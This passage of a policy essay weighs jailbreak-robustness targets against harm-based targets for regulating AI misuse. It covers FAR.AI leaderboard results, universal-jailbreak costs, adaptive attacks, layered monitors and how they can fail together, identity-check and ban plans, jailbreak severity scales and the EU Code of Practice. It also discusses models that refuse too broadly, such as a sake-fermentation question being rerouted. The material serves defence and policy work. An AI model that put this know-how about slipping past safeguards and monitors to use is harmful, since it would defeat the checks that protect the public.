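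Companies also disagree about which jailbreaks matter. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, said in a podcast interview, Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, that one developer may treat a jailbreak as an emergency while another declines to work on a similar one. A common scale may help, and Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed rating jailbreaks much as security experts rate software flaws. The ratings would cover how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. Rating the capability unlocked would bring a robustness score closer to measuring uplift.

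MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* describes a "Resilience Gap", the difference between a model's safety under normal conditions and its safety under attack. A model that gave harmful answers as readily without a jailbreak as with one would have no gap, so a regulator who used this measure would also need to set a minimum level of safety under normal conditions.

### What the score leads a developer to buy

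FAR.AI's own recommendations show where a developer who wanted a better score would spend its money. Timm and colleagues make five:

- screen the model's written reasoning before it answers
- monitor activity inside the model for signs that it is about to give harmful help
- run independent filters on requests and answers
- train the model to put its developer's rules above a user's instructions
- test combinations of jailbreaks and not just single ones

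Three of these are classifiers, one strengthens refusal training, and one adds more testing. None concerns the user's identity or the account's past activity.

The test results also give some indication of how much the outer layer of screening contributes. Claude Fable 5's service blocked all 360 plain requests before the model generated an answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro's service blocked nearly all the biology requests but none of the cyber ones, and its universal jailbreaks were outside biology. A service can also do well without much early blocking. GPT-5.6 Sol's stopped fewer than 3% of chemical requests at that stage and still had no universal jailbreak, so its protection must have come from the model's own refusals or from later checks. A robustness target would leave a developer free to choose among these defenses.

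Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that if he could keep only one layer of defense, he would monitor the model's reasoning and answers. Even a jailbroken model usually describes the harmful thing it is about to do while it reasons, and a separate monitor can look for that. His second choice was training the model to reason about whether to refuse. He was more cautious about monitors that read the model's internal activity. Developers like them because they cost little to run, but an attack that disguises the harm in that activity may get past the monitor as well as the model. A company that added several cheap layers to improve its score could end up with defenses that fail together.

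Gleave estimates that a developer needs about a year of work, with feedback from outside testers, to make its safeguards in a domain reasonably robust. A regulator who announced a target shortly before enforcing it would mostly reward companies that had already started this work.

### What the tests leave out

FAR.AI excluded *adaptive attacks*, in which the attacker adjusts each attempt based on the model's earlier responses. Timm and colleagues explain that these attacks work especially well against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. But they cost too much to run across so many combinations and requests. The tests therefore distinguish weak safeguards from decent ones much better than they distinguish decent ones from excellent ones. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored zero, so neither developer could improve its score by strengthening its safeguards.

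Tests by determined experts fill some of this gap. In December 2025, Davies reported that the AI Security Institute had found ways past the safeguards of every leading system it tested. Its experts needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for some other harmful content. By the time of the leaderboard, Gleave estimated that finding a universal jailbreak in the strongest models took weeks of work. The two estimates come from different teams and tests, but together they suggest that the best safeguards have improved a great deal and can still be beaten.

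Public contests test adaptive attacks by people of mixed skill. In one that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, the share of attempts that broke a model's safeguards ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Even if each attempt had only an independent 0.3% chance of success, an attacker would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 1,000. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that, by developers' own figures, attackers with ten tries got past a model's defenses about half the time. An independent 7% chance per try would be enough to produce that result. A robustness target would have to specify the number of tries, because a model that usually withstands a single try can still fail often when attackers get ten.

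Timm and colleagues never mention account bans when they describe FAR.AI's method, and this omission matters more for the choice between targets. About one random attack in 16 was universal for Grok 4.5, so an attacker who screened 16 candidates on eight requests each and then confirmed the winner would send more than 200 harmful requests. A developer that monitored its accounts would have many chances to notice. If it banned the attacker halfway through, the search might cost far more than $58.

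Gleave thinks bans provide little assurance so far, because misusers can easily open new accounts or buy access from resellers. As a remedy, he suggests requiring a deposit of, say, $500, which a user would lose if the developer banned the account before the money was spent. Losing one deposit would cost an attacker more than eight times FAR.AI's average cost for Grok 4.5. A tester could easily add the deposit to FAR.AI's cost formula.

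The tests also didn't cover vetted users, since the testers used each company's standard commercial service. A robustness target might still encourage tiered access indirectly. Gleave expects developers to refuse broadly in areas that bring in little money, and to serve the few specialists who need answers through programs for trusted users. Moving dangerous capabilities out of the public version would improve a developer's score, even if the developer vetted the specialists carelessly.

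Broad refusal also hinders legitimate users, but FAR.AI's tests don't measure this because they included no legitimate requests. When Gleave asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the service treated it as a biology question and passed him to a less capable model. He argues that such broad restrictions are acceptable in biology but much less so in cybersecurity, where legitimate programming looks a lot like attack work and brings in much of the revenue.

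### Scoring useful answers as well as refusals

False positives are the easiest of these omissions to repair. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a benchmark that grades what a model should answer as well as what it should refuse. Fifteen experts with doctoral-level knowledge wrote its 542 requests and agreed on how to sort them:

- 249 requests for the most dangerous information, which a model should refuse to everyone
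- 149 requests about research that could help or harm, which it should refuse to the public but answer for verified researchers
- 144 harmless requests, some of them close to dangerous subjects, which it should always answer

SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, ran the benchmark on 52 models from ten developers. The least cautious model refused fewer than 10% of the requests that are too dangerous to answer for the public, and the most cautious refused almost all of them. Many models answered every harmless request, and even the worst answered 75%. The models that refused the most dangerous requests answered somewhat fewer harmless ones, but the harmless requests they refused were mostly on the edge of a dangerous subject. On this evidence, a developer can improve its safeguards a great deal before it blocks much ordinary biology.

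During the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous requests rose by almost 30% over about three months, after Google began blocking some requests before they reached the model. Its answers to harmless requests did not get worse. In the same period, GPT-5.5 Pro and Grok 4.20 became less likely to refuse dangerous requests. A developer can thus strengthen or weaken its safeguards without releasing a new model, and a regulator who tested only at release would miss the change.

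BioTIER doesn't yet include jailbreaks, although SecureBio plans to add them. Its scores measure how a model responds to someone who asks directly, so a model could score well and still be easy to jailbreak. The middle group of requests allows for tiered access in principle, but the refusal score counts those requests as ones to decline, so a developer that built a careful program for verified researchers would get no extra credit for it.

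An index launched on December 1, 2026 combines the two kinds of test. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a score based on five evaluations, one of which tests whether models still refuse harmful requests under common forms of attack. The score averages a model's refusals of harmful requests with its answers to harmless ones, giving refusals more weight. A regulator could adopt such a score as a robustness target that no longer rewards needless refusals.

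### The objection that a pass proves little

FAR.AI describes its standard as a floor. It agrees that an expert may need only weeks to break a model that passes its test, so a pass doesn't show that the model is secure. If a model fails, FAR.AI says, someone can break it with widely available techniques that competing companies already defend against.

A robustness target can set a useful minimum without certifying that a system is safe. Building inspectors don't certify that a house will survive every earthquake, but they can reject one that lacks reinforcement its neighbors have. Cheap tests suit this purpose because, as Timm and colleagues argue, a developer can use the same automated search to find and repair weaknesses. Regulators would need to raise the minimum regularly, though. FAR.AI plans to revise its standard as attacks and defenses change, and a regulator who wrote the July version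 into law would soon be testing for outdated jailbreaks.

A floor also has to cover the models that misusers can reach. FAR.AI left *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run, out of the first version of its leaderboard while it worked out a fair standard for them. These models would do badly on the current standard. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reported that low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 98% to 100% of attempts. On BioTIER, the best open-weight model refused fewer than half of the dangerous requests. Developers can't make people who run a model on their own computers keep filters around it, so several of the defenses FAR.AI recommends are unavailable. Holding these models to the same floor would effectively require their developers to withhold capabilities or find much more durable training methods.

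FAR.AI's reply addresses only what a pass means, but a failure can mislead too. A developer that sold a poorly protected model only to vetted laboratories would fail the Minimal Standard even if no harm resulted. A regulator could avoid this by applying the standard only to services open to the public, but would then need another way to judge whether private services vet their customers properly.

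## The case for harm targets

Supporters of harm targets think a developer whose vetted customers never misuse its model should pass, even if the model is easy to jailbreak. The public wants fewer poisonings, thefts and hacked hospitals, and cares about a model's refusals only as far as they prevent these harms.

Supporters of harm targets also argue that developers know more than regulators about which precautions are worth taking. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, points out that a regulator who writes safety rules must estimate the risk and each rule's costs and benefits, although the companies that train the models understand these better, so some rules will probably be too strict and others too lax. Rules can also make companies adopt established practices, but they do little to make them look for new ones. A company that expects to pay for harm has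 a reason to search for the cheapest way to prevent it.

A target that names no method lets the developer act at any point on the route to harm. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) call this route the "Misuse Chain", in which someone acquires the capabilities they need and misuses them, harm follows, and others respond. Some of those capabilities have nothing to do with AI. A person running a propaganda campaign needs social media accounts that look authentic, and platforms can make such accounts harder to get. Anderljung and Hazell warn that restricting AI capabilities may reduce legitimate use more than misuse. A developer free to choose its defenses can look for the ones that hinder its customers least.

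### A plan that tolerates jailbreaks

One proposal from AI safety research describes how a developer might prevent catastrophic misuse even if people can still jailbreak its models. It dates from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 2, and assumes safeguards no more robust than theirs. The threat is a small team who want to make a biological weapon but aren't top experts. They would get stuck on their own, but an AI could give them many hours of advice that human experts would refuse to give.

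The plan has five steps:

1. The developer removes biology data, especially on virology and synthetic biology, from its general model's training data, and checks that the model knows little about the subject.
2. It trains a second version on the removed data and offers it through a separate *endpoint*, a service with its own access rules. It charges perhaps five times the normal price, to pay for the safeguards and to discourage people from using the service when they don't need it.
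3. Users of this endpoint prove who they are, for example with a passport.
4. Several AI monitors, built in different ways, look for requests related to weapons and for attempts at jailbreaking. Human experts review the most suspicious requests.
5. The developer permanently bans anyone it finds seeking a weapon and refers them to the FBI. It also bans people who try to jailbreak the model.

The developer trains the biology model to refuse dangerous requests too, but the plan doesn't depend much on this.

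Monitoring might work because a misuser has to escape notice many times. Suppose human experts can review only the most suspicious 0.1% of requests, and a skilled misuser's request has just a 5% chance of being among them. A misuser who needs 100 answers would have a 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, chance of escaping review every time, so the developer would catch about 99.4% of such people before they finish. The same monitor would look very weak if a tester scored it one request at a time, because it would miss 95% of dangerous requests.

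The same calculation shows how much depends on the number of requests:

| Requests needed | Chance of catching the misuser |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% |
| 30 | 79% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 1 | 5% |

The plan assumes that a weapon-maker needs at least hundreds of requests. That assumption was more plausible for a model that worked like a patient tutor than it would be for one that surpassed human experts. A better model can do more of the weapon-maker's work in a few answers.

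The calculation also assumes that each request is a separate chance of detection, which would be false if one jailbreak fooled every monitor. The plan is meant to prevent this by using varied monitors and banning people before they have made many attempts. A developer who adopted the plan would therefore still need some robustness, mostly in its monitors.

The number of legitimate users matters because people have to review what the monitors flag. If the monitors flagged one request in a thousand, 10,000 biologists each sending 50 requests a day would produce 500 flagged requests a day, which a team of experts could review. A general chatbot receiving a billion requests a day would produce a million. The plan therefore moves biology to a separate service.

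Detection also has to end the attempt. Someone who had shown a passport would risk prison if caught, as well as a ban.

Even a 99.4% chance of catching each would-be weapon-maker isn't enough if many people try. With 200 of them, there is about a 70% chance that at least one gets through. The plan therefore requires the developer to close the endpoint or make its detection much more reliable if the FBI has more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the developer's models.

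The plan for cybercrime is less strict. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so the main danger is that AI makes their work cheaper, and the harm grows with the number of requests they make. The developer might keep the damage below $100 million just by answering fewer than 100,000 criminal requests. It can't easily require identity checks for all programming help, so it monitors its main service, estimates the damage, and introduces checks if the estimate gets too high. A harm target would reward this adjustment, while a robustness target would give the developer no reason to estimate the damage.

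Competition could undermine the plan. A student studying viruses to make vaccines might accidentally trigger a ban and move to a competitor with laxer monitoring. Developers would then have a commercial reason to monitor less, unless their competitors faced the same target.

A regulator could check such a plan without waiting for harm. The proposal suggests hiring a team of experts in biology and AI who know in outline how the safeguards work. If the team tried to complete about 50 varied weapons requests, they should be very likely to get caught before they finished. Like a prompt test, this measures resistance to attack, but it scores a whole campaign by an identified user, so identity checks and monitoring count towards the result.

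### Misuse without a jailbreak

Some misuse doesn't require getting around any safeguard. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give the example of phishing emails, which trick people into opening a malicious link or attachment. Such an email may only tell someone about an urgent deadline at work. The malicious part is the web page or the attachment, which the model never sees. To make a model refuse every request for a phishing email, a developer would have to make it refuse to write any emails.

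Propaganda poses the same difficulty. A propagandist could ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterward. In both cases the model has answered an ordinary request, so a prompt test would not count either as a successful attack. A developer could therefore get a perfect robustness score even if thieves were using its model to write emails.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that most defenses against misuse belong outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses stop phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. They also think identifying malicious accounts afterward is much easier than judging requests as they arrive. An analyst can look at hundreds of requests together and sometimes match them to an attack that has already happened. A harm target would reward a developer for identifying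 these accounts. It would reward spending on email scanners only if it counted total harm, since scanners also stop messages written with competitors' models.

Their argument is more convincing for fraud and hacking, where context matters more, than for some other kinds of misuse. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply to their essay, argues that some safeguards belong in the model, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user intends. Biology may be a larger exception than they allowed. They wrote that most of a weapon-maker's questions would concern synthetic biology in general, but the SecureBio experts who wrote the BioTIER requests agreed that a model should refuse many of those requests whoever was asking. This shows that a request alone can be enough to justify refusal, though it doesn't show what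 real misusers ask.

### What liability would make a developer buy

The most familiar way to enforce a harm target through penalties is to make developers liable to victims, and part of this liability already exists. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), American law generally requires everyone, including AI developers, to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property. They imagine a company that releases a powerful model without careful testing or effective safeguards. A criminal uses the model to make a computer worm that he couldn't otherwise have made, and the worm does millions of dollars of damage. The company may have to pay for the damage, even though the criminal chose to attack.

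A court would ask whether the company could have foreseen the misuse. Developers would find this hard to deny, because many have warned publicly about misuse of their own models. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability for foreseeable shootings, and American states could similarly disagree about AI.

The legal standard affects which defenses a developer adopts. Under negligence, a company is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, and courts treat a departure from common industry practice as strong evidence of that failure. A developer therefore has good reason to copy its competitors. Identity checks were not yet common practice in 2025, so a developer that skipped them would have faced little risk from a comparison with the rest of the industry.

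Under *strict liability*, the developer pays for the harm however careful it was. This is much closer to a pure harm target than negligence law, which also judges the developer's conduct. The developer gains from any defense that reduces its expected liability by more than the defense costs, even if nobody else uses it. Weil favors strict liability partly for this reason. Van der Merwe and colleagues worry that it could discourage useful AI development, since developers would bear the full cost of the harm without receiving all the benefits.

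A mass shooting in Canada offers some evidence of how pressure over harm affects a developer's behavior. In June 2025 OpenAI's automated system detected an account that broke its rules on violence. OpenAI banned the user after a human review but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the same person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then discovered that the shooter had opened a second account. Lawsuits allege that an internal safety team had recommended telling the police and that company leaders overruled it (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). O'Leary (2026), an OpenAI vice president, wrote to a Canadian minister that the reviewers hadn't found credible and imminent planning.

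In the same letter, about two weeks after the shooting, OpenAI promised to strengthen its criteria for reporting users to the police, set up direct contacts with Canadian police, and improve its detection of banned users who return. It also promised to review the thresholds at which its systems flag possible violence and direct distressed users to local help. Most of these measures concern account monitoring, and they would earn little or no credit in a prompt test.

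This is evidence about public and political pressure more than about liability. Canadian ministers had met OpenAI that week, while the first group of lawsuits that The Straits Times mentions came in April. Legal pressure has since grown. *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported 30 new suits over the shooting, and *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reported that the province was suing the company for failing to notify the authorities.

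Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, describes an American bill that would help third parties sue AI developers. Senators from both parties have also called for civil and criminal liability for misuse, arguing that liability would give companies more incentive to prevent it, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

### Catastrophes too rare to punish

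Penalties for harm work poorly if the harm almost never happens. Suppose ten developers each have a one-in-1,000 chance per year of contributing to a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does so within ten years is 90%. If one of the ten were ten times as dangerous as the others, the chance would still be 83%. A regulator who waited for a catastrophe would probably treat the more dangerous developer the same as the others.

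Weil's solution is to punish near misses, cases of limited harm that could easily have been much worse. In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury finds that using the system also created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of compensation. That system acted against its users' wishes, but a court could treat misuse the same way. It might punish a developer after a small poisoning if the model had helped with a method that could have killed thousands.

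American law is an obstacle to this, because courts usually award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and are reluctant to set them at a high multiple of the compensation. In Weil's example, they are 200 times the compensation. These damages also cover the full risk only if every such use of an AI system leads to a near miss and a successful lawsuit. If one in ten did, the damages would have to be ten times larger.

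Near misses could also become a misleading target. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil concedes that companies might work to eliminate near misses without doing much about catastrophes. A developer might concentrate on clumsy amateurs, who cause small, traceable incidents, and neglect a skilled group that would cause no incident until its attack succeeded. Weil would therefore tie damages closely to how much preventing the smaller harm also reduces the larger risk. Weil acknowledges in *The limits of liability* (2024) that this kind of liability doesn't work if near misses are unlikely to occur at all.

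Rarity is much less of a problem for fraud and computer intrusion. If investigators traced 1,000 frauds to a developer's model one year and 500 the next, chance couldn't plausibly explain the fall. A regulator could reward the improvement within a year or two, without asking anyone to estimate a tiny probability. But success against fraud would be weak evidence about the risk of a biological attack, for which a misuser might need far fewer answers from the model.

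### Harm beyond what a company can pay

In an earlier example, a developer that could pay at most $20 billion refused to spend $50 million to remove a one-in-1,000 chance of $100 billion in harm. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks whether real AI companies could pay $20 billion. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, chose this figure because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Based on figures from mid-2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay it, while smaller startups would probably go bankrupt. It was unclear whether OpenAI and Anthropic could pay, because they might have had to raise the money from investors. Both have grown enormously since, so a $20 billion bill threatens them less now, but a $1 trillion bill would still be a serious threat.

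Insurance can make a risky model cost its developer money before anything goes wrong, because the developer has to pay premiums. It also gives the insurer a reason to inspect the developer's precautions and charge more if they are weak. Weil would require more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer to cover it, or investors to put up enough money, couldn't release the model.

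Trout believes insurance already covers most small AI accidents, but that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and critical infrastructure failures. Trout therefore recommends a legal requirement that covers only catastrophes and encourages the main developers to form a specialized insurer, ideally one they own together. Insurance can make companies more careless because someone else pays for their mistakes, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's monitoring more than offsets that carelessness.

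Insurance wouldn't fully solve the problem in the earlier example. Suppose the developer bought $20 billion of cover and could pay another $20 billion itself. A fair premium would cost $20 million a year, and the developer's own expected payment would be another $20 million. The $40 million total is still less than the cost of the $50 million defense. The remaining $60 billion of harm would fall on the public.

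An insurer would also have to decide which precautions to require. Like a regulator, it might settle for something easy to inspect, such as a good score on a prompt test. The developer would then face a robustness target set by its insurer.

The forecast version of a harm target applies before release, so it does not depend on whether the company could pay for the harm. Van der Merwe and colleagues likewise recommend that regulators require precautions in advance against harms larger than a company could pay for.

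### Forecasts the developer can shade

The forecast version has its own weakness because the developer supplies the forecast. If the developer understated each of the five factors in the earlier formula for expected harm by 20%, the result would fall by about two-thirds. Honest experts often disagree by more than 20%, so a regulator would struggle to prove any one figure wrong. A developer slightly over the limit might find it cheaper to hire more optimistic experts than to buy another defense.

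Weil answers a similar objection about punitive damages by arguing that every policy for reducing AI risk rests on an estimate of that risk, even if nobody writes it down. A regulator who decides that an attack success rate of 5% is low enough has made a judgment about harm. This is true, but the regulator makes one judgment for all companies, while under the forecast version each developer makes it about its own product.

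A regulator could limit how much developers shade their harm forecasts by setting standard values for the factors that don't depend on the developer, such as the number of people who attempt biological attacks and the damage an attack would do. If the developer could estimate only the chances that an attacker gets access and gets answers, shading both by 20% would lower the forecast by 36%. Outsiders can also test these two factors by trying to defeat the identity checks and running prompt tests. The regulator would then be using robustness scores again, but as one input to the forecast.

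Frequent harms provide another check on a developer's forecasts. A developer that forecast 1,000 cases of fraud and then contributed to 5,000 would have trouble defending its forecasts about rarer events. This gives it some reason to forecast honestly, if someone can trace the fraud.

### Tracing harm to one model

A person whose bank password is stolen may never learn that the thief used AI, let alone which model. Van der Merwe and colleagues use this case to show how hard it can be to prove that a developer caused an injury. If victims traced only one fraud in ten to the right developer, that developer would pay for a tenth of the harm and have too little reason to prevent the rest.

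Records make attribution easier. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, a judge ordered the release of the shooter's ChatGPT conversations with most redactions removed (The News International, *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits*, 2026). Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers could also keep a database of what their models write and compare it with text found online, or add hidden statistical patterns that identify the source. A criminal might remove such a pattern by paraphrasing the text with another system, and a database of users' conversations raises privacy concerns.

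A record of a conversation doesn't prove that the developer is responsible for what followed. In a case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If several models would have given a criminal the same help, each developer can also argue that the crime would have happened without its model. Harm is harder to trace to open-weight models, because someone who runs a model on their own computer leaves no record with its developer. A victim who wins in court may be unable to collect damages from a developer abroad.

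A harm target can even discourage developers from looking for misuse. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs rely heavily on the fact that OpenAI flagged and reviewed the shooter's account. A company that had never monitored its users would have had no such warning. Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that liability for negligence will lead companies to avoid investigating or documenting risks, because the records could later help someone sue them. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar problem with testing before release. If a developer finds that its model is useful for hacking and cannot prevent this, it must admit that it is releasing the model anyway, so it may prefer not to test for this.

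Strict liability would weaken this incentive, because the developer would owe the same amount whether or not it knew about the risk. Records could still help victims trace the harm to the developer, however. Legislators could also require companies to investigate and document risks, and let courts count this work as evidence of reasonable care. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly propose requiring everyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet set standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. A regulator who adopted these duties would be adding rules about conduct to the harm target.

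## The case for combining them, and what current rules ask for

A regulator could combine the two targets by setting a robustness floor for services open to the public, judging each developer's defenses as a whole by residual harm, and weighting every safeguard failure by its consequences. Outsiders could check whether a service meets the floor by repeating the robustness tests. Judging residual harm would give developers credit for identity checks and account bans, which those tests miss. The weights would help developers decide what to fix first, because a jailbreak that unlocks facts from a school textbook deserves less effort than one that unlocks a working attack plan.

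The earlier example of a developer choosing between a better classifier and identity checks shows what the floor adds. Suppose the regulator requires that fewer than 10% of attacks succeed and fewer than 10% of misusers persist. The classifier alone fails because 14% of misusers persist, and identity checks alone fail because 20% of attacks still succeed. The developer has to buy both, which lowers the share of misusers who persist to 2%.

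Suppose the developer overestimates its identity checks, and a banned user can buy a new verified account in one hour. Under a harm target alone, the developer would buy only the identity checks and forecast that 8% of misusers would persist, when in fact 58% would. Under the combined rule, it would also buy the classifier, and 13% would persist. The floor therefore limits the harm from the developer's mistake, although it doesn't reveal the mistake.

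This protection doubles the developer's costs. If the identity checks work as claimed, the classifier only lowers the share from 8% to 2%, and the money might have prevented more harm elsewhere. A regulator could avoid the added cost by setting a floor that only careless developers fail. With a floor of 25%, the developer in the example would already pass and could choose identity checks, but the public would lose its protection against false claims about how well those checks work. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard, which *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* presents as a shared floor, is a modest one of this kind.

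### Weighting a jailbreak by what it unlocks

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for weighting jailbreaks, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity. It followed a dispute with the US government over how serious one jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners were working on the scale with Anthropic, according to Quartz (2026). It covers only cybersecurity and scores a jailbreak on four axes:

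- capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have
- breadth: how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on
- ease of weaponization: how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the jailbreak into a working attack
- discoverability: how easily an attacker could find or obtain it

Capability gain concerns expertise in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using AI models, so a jailbreak can score high on one and low on the other. If a jailbroken model produces many answers and only some work, capability gain falls because the attacker still needs an expert's judgment to pick the ones that work.

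The scorer adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from 0 ("informational") to 4 ("critical"). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it, but doesn't specify the multiple. If it were five, a level 4 jailbreak would count 125 times as much as a level 1 jailbreak. A regulator could weight failures this way, and a developer with one level 4 jailbreak would then do worse than a developer with 100 level 1 jailbreaks.

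If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0, however easy it is to find and use. Anthropic illustrates this with a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. At that time, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have given an attacker something new, so it would get a higher level. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak adds nothing and gets level 0. An attack success rate would count one success in each case, because the model does the same thing.

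The scale therefore measures a form of uplift by comparing a jailbroken model with what is available at the time of scoring. Anthropic includes other companies' widely available models in that comparison, so a jailbreak's severity can fall when a competitor releases a dangerous model, just as measured uplift can.

Scorers must judge which tools attackers already have and how much the jailbreak adds to them. They may raise the final level if they think the calculation understates the risk, for example because the developer can't fix the weakness soon or because the jailbreak works together with others. They can't lower it. This restriction is useful because, as Gleave warns, AI laboratories have an incentive to play down the severity of what outside researchers find. But a developer that scored jailbreaks of its own models could still start with a low estimate of the capability gain.

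*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that the US government assess jailbreaks itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and judge its severity on four axes. Three of these resemble Anthropic's. The fourth, "depth", is whether a jailbreak works for a single exchange, a whole conversation, or a long task that the model carries out by itself.

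The CNAS proposal also ties the developer's response to the severity of the jailbreak. The developer might only need to patch a minor jailbreak, but for a worse one it might have to limit access to people with verified identities or close the service to the public. Anthropic's four axes don't cover whether a developer would have identified or banned the person using a jailbreak, but under the CNAS proposal, a bad enough robustness failure could lead directly to identity checks.

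### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice already has both parts of a combined rule, although neither contains a number. Companies can show that they meet the AI Act's duties for the most advanced general-purpose models by following the code. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The rules on misuse are in the code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these duties.

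The harm part resembles the forecast version of a harm target. Before selling a model, a company has to identify the serious risks, estimate how likely and severe the harm would be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, Measure 4.2 requires the company to restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add defenses, and assess the risk again. The company also has to tell the Commission's AI Office how the model's risk with defenses on compares with its risk at full capability.

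Under Measure 4.1, however, the company sets its own risk acceptance criteria and explains why they are good enough. It can estimate the risk as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros, or with a word such as "moderate" or "critical".

The acceptance criteria are normally risk tiers, which the company must define "in terms of model capabilities". Adding estimates of risk is optional. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. If tiers don't suit a risk, the company can sometimes use other criteria, but capability tiers are compulsory for the four risks that the Code itself specifies, which include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and large-scale cyberattacks.

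These tiers move the harm part back toward testing. A model sold only to vetted laboratories falls in the same tier as an equally capable one open to anonymous users, although the second is likely to cause much more harm. Each company must also describe the defenses it would need at each tier. A company that has already tested its model's capability will probably find it easiest to use another test to show that it has enough protection.

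Capability tiers are also hard to set. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) points out that a hacking ability that is advanced today may later become an ordinary defensive technique. Since defenders need many of the same abilities as attackers, a high score on a hacking test doesn't show how much harm to expect.

Measure 5.1 requires defenses to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Fine-tuning attacks retrain a model to remove its safeguards. The Code doesn't specify how much robustness is sufficient, but companies must take into account how they release the model. A company that served only vetted users could therefore argue that it needed less resistance to jailbreaks.

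The same measure gives examples of defenses, including filtering training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and staged access. Staged access can mean "limiting API access to vetted users", where an API is the connection through which other software uses the model. The Code thus recognizes defenses that act at several points in an attempted misuse. It also lists tools that help others reduce the risk, so a developer could seek credit for helping people outside the company defend themselves.

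A defense on the list doesn't count automatically, because companies must test their defenses, and test them more thoroughly the more their risk decision depends on them. If a company relied on vetting its customers, it would have to test the vetting, as the hypothetical developer does in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues. But the Code's two examples of adversarial pressure, fine-tuning and jailbreaking, are both attacks on the model, so a company would get more guidance on testing a classifier than on testing whether someone could pass its identity checks with false documents.

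The Code also pushes companies toward the *state of the art*, which it defines as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond accepted best practice. Under its first recital, appropriate measures "will often require Signatories to adopt at least the state of the art", though a company can use a less advanced measure if that measure conclusively rules out the risk. If one developer finds a much better classifier, its competitors may have to match it. American negligence law, by contrast, mostly pushes companies to follow common practice.

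The Code's wording is firmer for measurement than for defenses. Companies must use at least state-of-the-art methods to evaluate models, estimate risk and test their safeguards. The safeguards must be "appropriate", which the Code defines to include ordinary best practices as well as the state of the art. A company with state-of-the-art tests could therefore use more conventional defenses and still argue that it complied. A company that preferred an unusual defense could cite another recital, which says that regulators and others should recognize alternatives that produce equal or better safety more efficiently.

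After release, the company has to keep monitoring. The Code's examples include logging use with privacy protections, watching public forums for signs of misuse, and collecting information about people who break the rules of use. This monitoring is mainly for updating the company's risk estimate. The examples don't include suspending or banning the people the company catches.

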